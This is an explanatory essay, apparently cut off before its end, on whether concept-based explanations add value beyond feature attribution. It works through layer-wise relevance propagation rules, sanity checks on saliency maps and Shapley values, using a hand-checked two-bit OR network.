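# What concept-based explanations add to feature attribution: LRP, Shapley values and PredDiff as baselines

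## What is being compared, and what would count as added value?

Explanation methods in machine learning describe how a trained model arrives at its predictions. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for its share in one prediction. Concept-based explanation scores recurring patterns that researchers find inside the model, such as "wheel" or "fur". Its supporters hold that it adds something attribution leaves out. To test that claim, we need to define some terms and decide what "adds" should mean, because supporters have meant different things by it.

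### One prediction, explained twice

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, usually three per pixel, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With only two classes, logits of 4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Explanations often start from the logit because the probability of "dog" also changes when the logit for "cat" changes.

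Most current classifiers are neural networks, in which several hidden layers lie between input and output. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights, adds up the results and applies some simple rule to the sum. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In many networks the last step is just a weighted sum, which Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write in the form

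logit for class k = w_k · a + b_k

where a is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, w_k the list of weights for class k, and b_k a constant.

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it counted towards the output. For a photograph, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, with strong colours over the pixels that counted most. Concept-based explanation describes what happens in the model's hidden layers, between input and output. A concept is a direction or subspace in a hidden layer's activation space, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to represent one recurring pattern.

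*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, compares a heatmap with a concept explanation of the same mistake. ResNet50, a widely used image network, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The heatmap marks the pixels that mattered for that answer. The concept explanation identifies two patterns and marks where each one lies in the picture. Fel and colleagues interpret one as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other as "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably included no astronaut's trousers. The concept explanation therefore offers a reason for the mistake in addition to showing where the relevant parts of the picture are.

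In this example, people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants". The method returns a direction in a hidden layer and image crops that match it strongly, and someone looks at the crops and names the direction. The picture was also chosen to illustrate a difference, so it does not show how often that difference arises.

Concept methods need a baseline, a simpler method that they must beat. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, name three attribution methods as baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the input. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. PredDiff (prediction difference analysis) measures how averaging out a feature changes the prediction.

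### Local, global, complete, faithful

A heatmap is a local explanation because it explains one prediction for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as everything it classifies as a zebra. Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the difference with a credit-risk model. A local explanation accounts for the decision on one bank customer, whereas an auditor may want to know how the model treats women compared with men.

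Vielhaben and colleagues reject drawing general conclusions about a model by looking through many heatmaps, because this invites confirmation bias. A viewer who expects the model to rely on ears will find ears, and nothing ties that imagined pattern to the model's computation. Conversely, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that a global catalogue of the patterns a network has learned doesn't show which of them it used for a particular image.

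An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a reference input. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 4, and an attribution gives 2.5 to the head, 1 to the body and 0.5 to the grass. The scores sum to 4, so each can be read as a share of the logit. Completeness is called conservation in the LRP literature and efficiency in the Shapley literature.

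Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distinguish faithfulness from interpretability. Humans can understand an interpretable explanation, whereas a faithful one reflects the model's internal computation. They call an explanation completely faithful if some rule can reconstruct the model's output from the explanation alone, for every input. They add that the rule should be simple, because it represents the mental calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Heatmaps rarely come with such a rule, so researchers use indirect checks, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output drops.

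Completeness is not enough to make an explanation of a single prediction faithful, although Vielhaben and colleagues credit it with doing so. It constrains only the total of the attributions, so the way that total is divided among the features needs a separate justification. For example, an attribution that put the whole logit on the top-left pixel of every photograph would be complete but worthless.

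### Where the comparison comes from

The phrase "beyond feature attribution" goes back to TCAV, a method for testing concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, for example, how sensitive "zebra" is to stripes. They describe a model's state in a space whose axes are pixel values and activations, and human thinking in a space whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An interpretation, in their view, translates between these spaces. They accept that the translation will be partial, since it may fail for some inputs and can never cover every concept people have.

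"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the paper that introduced TCAV, makes two criticisms of heatmaps. First, each heatmap covers a single picture. If the ears are brighter in one of two cat heatmaps, that doesn't show how much ears matter for "cat" in general. Second, users cannot choose which concepts a heatmap picks up. "Beyond" therefore originally meant explaining more than one picture and letting users choose what to ask, at least as much as it meant giving a richer account of any one prediction.

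Later papers made this criticism more specific. Achtibat and colleagues distinguish the question of "where" the relevant features are, which attribution maps address, from the question of "what" they are, which the maps leave open. For a bird that the network labels "Northern Flicker", a heatmap highlights the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts was decisive. Fel and colleagues write that heatmaps "show where the model looks but not what it sees". Kumar and Ahuja repeat this almost unchanged, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that methods which highlight pixels struggle to connect them to meaningful concepts.

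The claim that a heatmap shows where a model looks but not what it sees means that the heatmap ranks places in the input without showing which property of those places moved the logit. This is plausible for photographs but much weaker for some other data. In a bank's table, a high score on the "income" column already shows what counted, so "where" and "what" are nearly the same. This isn't true of a high score on one pixel, because a pixel has meaning only together with its neighbours. Yeh and colleagues make the related point that pixel weights may be at the wrong level of abstraction for human readers.

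Fel and colleagues also use the slogan to explain why heatmaps failed, or helped only marginally, in recent experiments with human users. Even if heatmaps lack a certain kind of information, the claim that people do badly because of this needs separate evidence.

### Three senses of added value

A concept explanation might add value by containing information that nobody could recover from the heatmap, by reflecting the model's computation more faithfully, or by helping people do better at some task.

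Whether a concept-based explanation adds information has to be judged against the heatmap, because no explanation adds information to the network and the photograph, from which the heatmap and the concept scores can both be computed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this for an ideally rational agent who knows how all the quantities in a decision problem are related. If the agent already has the input features and the model's prediction, an explanation computed from those two cannot improve its expected performance. A fairer test is whether two predictions could share a heatmap and still differ in their concept explanations. Achtibat and colleagues show something close to this with a network that estimates age from faces. For three faces, the heatmap falls on the eye region, but the concept explanations differ: large irides and round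 eyes for the age group 3 to 7, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for over 60. A viewer can see the wrinkles in the photograph, but the heatmap does not establish that the network based its estimate on them.

Information of this kind is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be true of the model. For example, a row of random numbers printed under a heatmap cannot be recovered from the heatmap. Kumar and Ahuja tested concept methods with their own measure and found that many visually compelling ones are not faithful. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, likewise start from the observation that concept methods applied to an already trained model do not always reflect it. An explanation can also score well on faithfulness and still be uninformative. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a single concept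 covering the entire object would score well without adding anything to an ordinary heatmap.

How much an explanation helps people is another separate quantity, which Guo and colleagues define exactly. They fix a task with a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world and a payoff for each combination of action and state. For example, a physician decides on a biopsy without knowing whether the disease is present. The behavioural value of an explanation is the average payoff people achieve with it minus the average payoff without it. This value depends on the task as much as on the explanation. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations changed accuracy by between minus 2 and plus 1 percentage points. The explanations contained little information relevant to the answer that people's own judgements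 had not already captured.

Faithfulness does not guarantee such a gain. Fel and colleagues report that their concept ranking tracks the model better than the TCAV score does, judging by how the logit changes when they remove or insert the top-ranked concepts. They also trained people with explanations to predict a network's answers on new images, then divided their accuracy by that of people trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. On a task where the network had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, the concept method scored 0.87, so any faithfulness its ranking had did not help those participants. The task may have been too hard, since none of the heatmap methods clearly beat 1 either.

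An improvement in people's performance also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about which words the model relied on, so the second gain can't have come from insight into the model. A user study that compared explanations only with no explanation could easily have counted random highlighting as a success.

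### A function small enough to check by hand

Photographs are poor examples for learning how the three attribution methods work, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. For a related purpose, Yeh and colleagues use a toy model that combines several independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, by exclusive or. With all the bits, one can compute the output exactly, but with any one missing, one can only guess, so the features matter only jointly.

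Ordinary OR is gentler and, for attribution, more awkward. Take two independent fair bits X and Y, and let the output be 1 if at least one of them is 1. As a network, the function is

f(x, y) = relu(x + y) − relu(x + y − 1)

where relu, the commonest simple rule in neural networks, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves all others alone. The network has one hidden layer with two units, and its output plays the part of the logit.

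| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The left-hand unit counts how many bits are on. The right-hand unit is active only when both bits are on. It is about the simplest thing one could call a concept, because it represents a pattern in the input that neither bit contains alone.

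The definition includes the formula with its two hidden units because LRP runs backwards through the layers and can't work from the list of outputs alone. It includes the fair-coin distribution because Shapley values and PredDiff need values to substitute for the bits they remove. The last row is awkward because, when both bits are 1, either could drop to 0 without changing the output, yet the output is 1 only because at least one of them is 1.

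## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with one logit and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's portion among the units below, and continues until every pixel or other input feature has a score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and called these portions relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. According to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues), the calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient, so fast implementations can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

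### One step down

Suppose unit k has relevance R_k. When the network made its prediction, each unit j in the layer below contributed a_j w_jk to unit k, that is, the activation of j times the weight of the connection. The basic rule hands R_k back in the same proportions:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k, where z_k = Σ_i a_i w_ik + b_k

Unit j usually feeds several units k and receives relevance from each of them, so its relevance is a sum over k. If j contributed 30% of k's total, it receives 30% of k's relevance. If j reduced the total, its share is negative, and the relevance it receives from k has the opposite sign to k's own.

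Bach and colleagues applied this rule to a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. They showed it a "2" but started the backward pass from the output for "6". Relevance was positive for the lower part of the digit, which looks much the same in a 2 and a 6, and negative for the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have. So a signed heatmap can show evidence both for and against a class.

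Without biases, the shares at each unit add up to 1, so the relevances in every layer add up to the logit. This property, called conservation, is LRP's version of completeness. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this constraint rather than by a particular formula, which leaves open how to divide the total. One of their counterexamples divides it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear classifier's output of 2, they get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, so the second feature is shown as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

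A bias is a constant that a unit adds whatever the input, so it doesn't come from any input feature. The basic rule assigns R_k (1 − b_k/z_k) to the inputs of unit k together and the rest to the bias. If the bias is 1 and the total z_k is 4, a quarter of the unit's relevance never reaches the features. If the bias is negative, the inputs together receive more than R_k and the bias receives a negative share. Bach and colleagues allow users to spread the bias's share over the inputs, which makes the inputs' shares sum to R_k again but requires another arbitrary decision.

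### Why different layers get different rules

The basic rule gives inputs very large shares of the relevance when their contributions nearly cancel. If unit k receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, its total is 0.1 and the shares are 50 and −49, which add up to 1. The epsilon rule shrinks such shares by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k. With ε = 0.1, the shares become 25 and −24.5. These add up to only 0.5 because the constant absorbs the other half. The epsilon rule therefore doesn't fully conserve relevance, and the loss occurs mainly at units where the contributions are weak or nearly cancel.

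Other rules favour the contributions that increased a unit's activation. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares. The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The activations there are zero or positive, and each sum includes the bias as the weight of an extra unit that is always 1.

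| Rule | Share of R_k that goes to unit j | Typical place in an image network |
|---|---|---|
| basic | a_j w_jk / z_k | the very top layers |
| epsilon | a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε) | fully connected layers near the output |
| gamma | a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) | convolutional layers |
| z-plus | a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺ | convolutional layers |

The more general alpha-beta rule computes the positive and negative shares separately and weights them by α and β, with α − β = 1. The z-plus rule is the case α = 1, β = 0.

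Samek and colleagues explain why they assign the rules by layer. The part of the network between the top layers and the output is simple, so a rule that follows it closely does little harm. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, are harder to handle because many of them are stacked. One can rarely tell whether an individual pixel helped or hindered the prediction. The gamma and z-plus rules favour positive contributions and so assign relevance to groups of pixels instead. The first layer needs another rule because pixel values can be negative, and the usual one takes account of the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

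*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes such mixtures as empirically more faithful than any single rule. However, according to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main problem with the modified rules is that users must adjust the parameters, or mix rules, depending on the dataset. Samek and colleagues see this freedom as useful, and suggest searching for the combination of rules that scores best if an objective score for explanation quality is available. I would be cautious about the results of such a search, because a high score is no longer independent evidence of the heatmap's quality once we have used the score to select the rules.

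### The OR network by hand

The OR network from the previous section is f(x, y) = relu(x + y) − relu(x + y − 1). At (1, 0) the left-hand unit has activation 1 and the right-hand unit 0. The left-hand unit takes the whole output of 1 and passes it to x, because y contributed nothing. The result is x = 1, y = 0, which is what most people would expect. (The right-hand unit's total is 0, so its shares involve a division by zero, but it has no relevance to pass on and we can count its messages as zero.)

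At (1, 1), the left-hand unit has activation 2 and the right-hand unit has activation 1. Their relevances are their contributions to the output, 2 and −1. The left-hand unit passes 1 to each bit. The right-hand unit sums the two bits and its bias, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so each bit's share is 1 and the bias's share is −1. Multiplying these shares by the unit's relevance of −1 gives −1 to each bit and +1 to the bias. Each bit therefore ends up with a relevance of 1 − 1 = 0, and the bias receives the entire output of 1.

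If we apply the z-plus rule in the first layer, the negative bias drops out and the two bits split the right-hand unit's −1 equally, so each bit ends up with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The next table adds the other two rules, also applied only in the first layer.

| Rule in the first layer | x and y at (1, 0) | x and y at (1, 1) | bias at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 and 0 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.91 |
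| gamma, γ = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 |
| z-plus | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

Under the gamma rule, each bit's score at (1, 1) is γ/(1 + 2γ), so a user can obtain any value from 0 up to almost 1/2 by choosing γ, without changing the network, the input or the prediction. The choice of rule is therefore part of the explanation, and an LRP heatmap of a photograph means little unless we know which rules produced it.

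The basic rule is sometimes more accurate than z-plus. For example, the network relu(x + y) − relu(y) outputs x when neither input is negative, so y has no influence there. At (1, 1), the basic rule correctly gives x = 1 and y = 0. The z-plus rule, used in both layers, discards the second unit because its contribution is negative. It assigns the whole output to the first unit and splits it equally between x and y, so y gets 1/2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a general weakness, since certain rules can assign relevance to a feature that doesn't affect the function's output.

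LRP also depends on how the network computes its function. The formula 1 − relu(1 − x − y) produces the same outputs as OR for all four pairs of bits. But at (1, 0) its only hidden unit is inactive, so the output bias of 1 absorbs all the relevance. Both bits get a relevance of 0, whichever rule we use in the first layer, although x received 1 in the original network.

At (1, 1), the original network's two hidden units had relevances of 2 and −1, because the network counted both bits and then subtracted something for the overlap. The basic rule loses this information in the last step, where the two effects cancel and leave only zeros. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, uses such hidden-layer scores.

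### The basic rule is gradient times input

The gradient of the logit with respect to a feature is the rate at which the logit changes when the feature changes slightly. Gradient times input, an older and simpler attribution method, multiplies that rate by the feature's value. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule provably gives the same result.

We want to show that every unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient, R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k. At the output this is true, because R is the logit itself and its gradient with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds for some layer. An active ReLU unit passes its total on unchanged, so a_k = z_k, and the message from k to j becomes

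(a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k

An inactive unit passes down neither relevance nor gradient. Summing the messages over all active units k gives a_j · ∂f/∂a_j by the chain rule. The equation therefore holds one layer further down, and we can repeat the argument down to the input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) state the equivalence in *When Explanations Lie* for networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations).

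This explains the two zeros at (1, 1). If either bit alone moves slightly up or down from 1, the output stays at 1, so both gradients are 0. The basic rule measures the effect of tiny changes, whereas people looking at an OR gate usually want to know what would happen if a bit were off.

The equivalence also explains why the basic rule produces speckled heatmaps in deep networks, whose gradients can differ sharply between almost identical inputs (gradient shattering). As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, gradient times input implicitly compares the input with a reference of zero, and LRP scores that resemble it share this reference. If black pixels have the value 0, they always score 0 under the basic rule, even when the prediction depended on their being black.

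### What deep Taylor decomposition tries to justify

So far the rules look like recipes that someone found to work. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive them from a principle. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x̃

If we choose a root x̃, a point where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the features. This works poorly for a whole deep network because, as Samek and colleagues explain, the network has many roots, few of them resemble real data, and the gradients at the roots are noisy.

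Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It treats the relevance of unit k as its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k c_k, and expands this around a reference point in the layer below. A ReLU is linear on its active side, so the expansion there is exact. The choice of reference point determines the rule. A point close to zero gives the basic rule, and a point moved slightly from zero towards the actual activations gives the epsilon rule. The gamma rule uses a point at the unit's threshold, reasonably close to the data. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) gives the reference points for several of the rules, including z-plus.

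This gives researchers a reason to prefer one rule to another, since they can ask whether the reference point is a plausible input. But it doesn't determine which answer is right. For the OR network's right-hand unit at (1, 1), any point on the line x + y = 1 can serve as the root, because the unit's total, x + y − 1, is zero there. The z-plus rule corresponds to the root (1/2, 1/2), which is not a possible pair of bits. The root (1, 0) is a possible pair, and with it the unit's −1 goes entirely to y, so the final scores are x = 1, y = 0. The root (0, 1) gives the reverse. All three expansions are exact, so researchers still have to choose a root, though that choice is easier to discuss than the choice of a rule.

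A second weak point is that c_k, which is treated as a constant, depends on the activations in the layer below, because the layers above depend on them. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence, which makes the approximation reasonable but doesn't prove it. Their derivation also covers the alpha-beta rule only in the z-plus case.

### Do the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned?

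An explanation of a trained network should change if the network's weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They compared the heatmaps before and after by eye and with several similarity measures. The plain gradient's heatmaps changed, but those from Guided BackProp, a variant that blocks negative signals on the way back, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They also tested networks trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed, though the similarity measures sometimes detected differences between maps that looked alike.

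LRP soon faced the same objection. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows an LRP heatmap for an image of a bird, computed on the image network VGG-16. The bird's outline is still visible after the learned weights in several blocks of layers have been replaced.

Sixt and colleagues provided a mathematical reason. Under the z-plus rule, each layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which maps every list to the same pattern, up to scale. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. After three layers, the first unit has 58% of the relevance if it all started at the first unit, and 56% if it all started at the second, because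 each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference. The heatmap then depends on the lower layers and hardly at all on the logit it should explain.

They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 validation images. They compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, and repeated the weight randomisation. They also replaced the relevances at some layer with random numbers, propagated these down and measured whether different random starts ended in the same pattern. All the modified backpropagation methods they tested lost information about the later layers, except DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input. On VGG-16, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" in the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. Much larger values avoided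 convergence but gave noisy maps.

In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they pass down through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory had predicted. The basic rule avoids the problem because it is gradient times input, and gradients can be positive or negative.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied by criticising the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. At least four of the six authors had also introduced LRP. The paper first compares the randomisation test with another test, which covers patches of an image with a blurred copy and measures how well each heatmap predicts the effect on the model's output. Several LRP variants and Guided BackProp did clearly better on this second test than the gradient and gradient times input, but the randomisation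 test ranks them lower.

Their explanation is partly statistical. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, includes the covariance between two heatmaps. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to the lowest possible, which the test counts as a success. A method that produced new random noise for every network would therefore pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

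The other part of the reply is that heatmaps should stay somewhat similar after randomisation, because some of the network's computation remains intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't make it affect the output, so a faithful heatmap must give it a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds and computed LRP heatmaps. The surface of a lake and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed prominent. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation were still correlated.

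I find this argument convincing against using the randomisation test to rank methods, but less convincing as a defence of z-plus, because two of the tests by Sixt and colleagues don't change the weights. If an intact network's heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are practically the same, the map doesn't explain "cat" rather than "dog", and neither noise in the gradient nor surviving lower layers changes that. The criticism is strongest when z-plus is used in every layer. Mixtures that use epsilon near the output can preserve differences between classes, though Sixt and colleagues still saw considerable convergence for a composite on ResNet-50.

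The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a useful heatmap has to pick out that object. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps represent the input information that the network used and should not be read as scores for the inputs. If that is right, a bird's outline in the heatmap can be informative even though a pixel's brightness isn't its share of the logit.

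### Attention, and LRP today

The rules so far are for units that add up inputs with fixed weights. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, some weights depend on the input. For each word, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors called values, which is a sum of products p · v of a weight p and a value v. The layer computes both factors from the same text. Gradient times input gives p · v to each factor, so the two scores add up to twice the product and conservation fails.

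Researchers had met the same problem in LSTMs, an older type of network for text, where gates with values between 0 and 1 multiply a signal. They tried giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between signal and gate, or dividing it in proportion to the two activations. Samek and colleagues report that giving everything to the signal worked best in standard LSTMs. They used this rule to explain a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects, and counted how often each word ranked among the three most relevant in a question. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, LRP ranked "shape" in the top three 5,534 times, while occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect, did so 3,001 times. With gradient times input, the most frequent words were "object", "the" and "thing". The LRP result is more plausible to a human reader,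 but that isn't evidence that it is more faithful.

*XAI beyond looking at heatmaps* (Binder, 2022) applies the same idea to attention by treating the attention weights as constants and sending relevance only to the values. This restores the familiar weighted sum, but the heatmap can no longer show which words caused the network to attend where it did. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) sends relevance through the weights too. It splits each product's relevance equally between the two factors and uses a Taylor expansion to derive a rule for the softmax, the function that turns comparison scores into attention weights.

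Researchers still use LRP in 2026, but they have not agreed on a set of rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 in every layer to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, and obtains scores that resemble gradient times input. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the epsilon, gamma, z-plus and alpha-beta rules on one fixed network, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rule. Any claim that a concept method outperforms LRP should specify the rule, because a gradient-like map and a z-plus map are very different baselines.

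## What do Shapley values compute?

At (1, 1), LRP gave each bit of the OR network a score between 0 and 1/2, depending on the rule, and it gave different scores to two networks with the same outputs. Two such networks get the same Shapley values, because these depend only on a model's outputs and not on its layers or weights. Lloyd Shapley introduced the values in 1953 in the theory of cooperative games, where players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in such a game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

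To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players in a game. The payoff v(S) is the model's output when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley values divide the output among the features.

### An average over orders of arrival

Suppose the features arrive one at a time. When feature i arrives, the payoff changes from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), where S contains the features that came earlier. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. Many orders share the same S, so with d features the average becomes

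φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S without i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the orders in which S can arrive before i, and the second counts the orders of the features that come after i. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each single feature 1/6 and the pair 1/3, so every coalition size has the same total weight.

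In the OR example, both bits are fair and independent, and v(S) averages the output over the bits outside S. With no bits known, the average output is 3/4.

| Input | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v({x, y}) | φ_x | φ_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| (0, 0) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 |

At (1, 1), the bit that comes first raises the payoff from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each bit comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/8. At (1, 0), x adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes after y, which averages to 3/8. y lowers the payoff from 3/4 to 1/2 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so it gets −1/8. In both rows, the scores add up to 1/4, the output minus its mean.

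LRP gave y a score of 0 at (1, 0) because a bit of 0 contributes nothing to any unit. The Shapley value compares y = 0 with an average input, in which y is 1 in half of the cases, so y gets a negative score.

### The axioms

Four conditions single out this way of dividing the payoff:

- Completeness: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
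- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if one payoff function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that helps show why no other division satisfies all four axioms. Apart from the constant v(∅), any payoff function is a sum of simple games, one for each group of features T. In the game for T, a coalition earns a fixed amount m(T) if it contains the whole group and nothing otherwise. Features outside T are dummies and those inside are interchangeable, so the first three axioms allow only one division, in which each member of T gets m(T)/|T|. By additivity, a feature's score in the full game is the sum of these shares.

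For OR at (1, 1), x alone is worth 1/4, y alone is worth 1/4, and the pair is worth −1/4 because the second 1 is redundant. Each bit takes half of the pair's amount, so it gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. At (1, 0), the amounts for x, y and the pair are 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. The final scores don't show how much of each score came from the bit alone and how much from the pair. LRP's last step loses information in a similar way when it merges the effects of the two hidden units.

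Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They replace symmetry and additivity with consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They prove that any other additive attribution method violates either consistency or completeness. The proof holds for a given payoff function v, so two methods can both compute exact Shapley values and satisfy every axiom but still disagree because they use different functions v.

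### What is the output when some features are missing?

In an economic game, the players' resources determine what a coalition can earn, but a trained model usually can't run with half of its inputs missing, so researchers must choose what to replace them with. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarise the results. The Shapley formula specifies only how to summarise the results. ConceptSHAP, which uses concepts as the players, also needs a removal rule.

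The simplest rule inserts a fixed reference input. Another averages over values from the data. On the OR network, these rules lead to different scores:

| Replacement for missing bits | v(∅) | x and y at (1, 1) | x and y at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| their mean, 1/2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/4 and −1/4 |
| average over both values | 3/4 | 1/8 and 1/8 | 3/8 and −1/8 |

The first row matches LRP with z-plus in the first layer. The second row has the same zeros at (1, 1) as LRP's basic rule. Lundberg and Lee offer the mean as a shortcut for models that are approximately linear, but OR isn't. The network outputs 1 at (1/2, 1/2), an input that never occurs. The polynomial x + y − xy agrees with the network on all four pairs of bits but outputs 3/4 there, and applying the shortcut to it gives each bit 1/8 at (1, 1). Shapley values therefore don't depend on the network's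 layers, but they can depend on its outputs for inputs that never occur.

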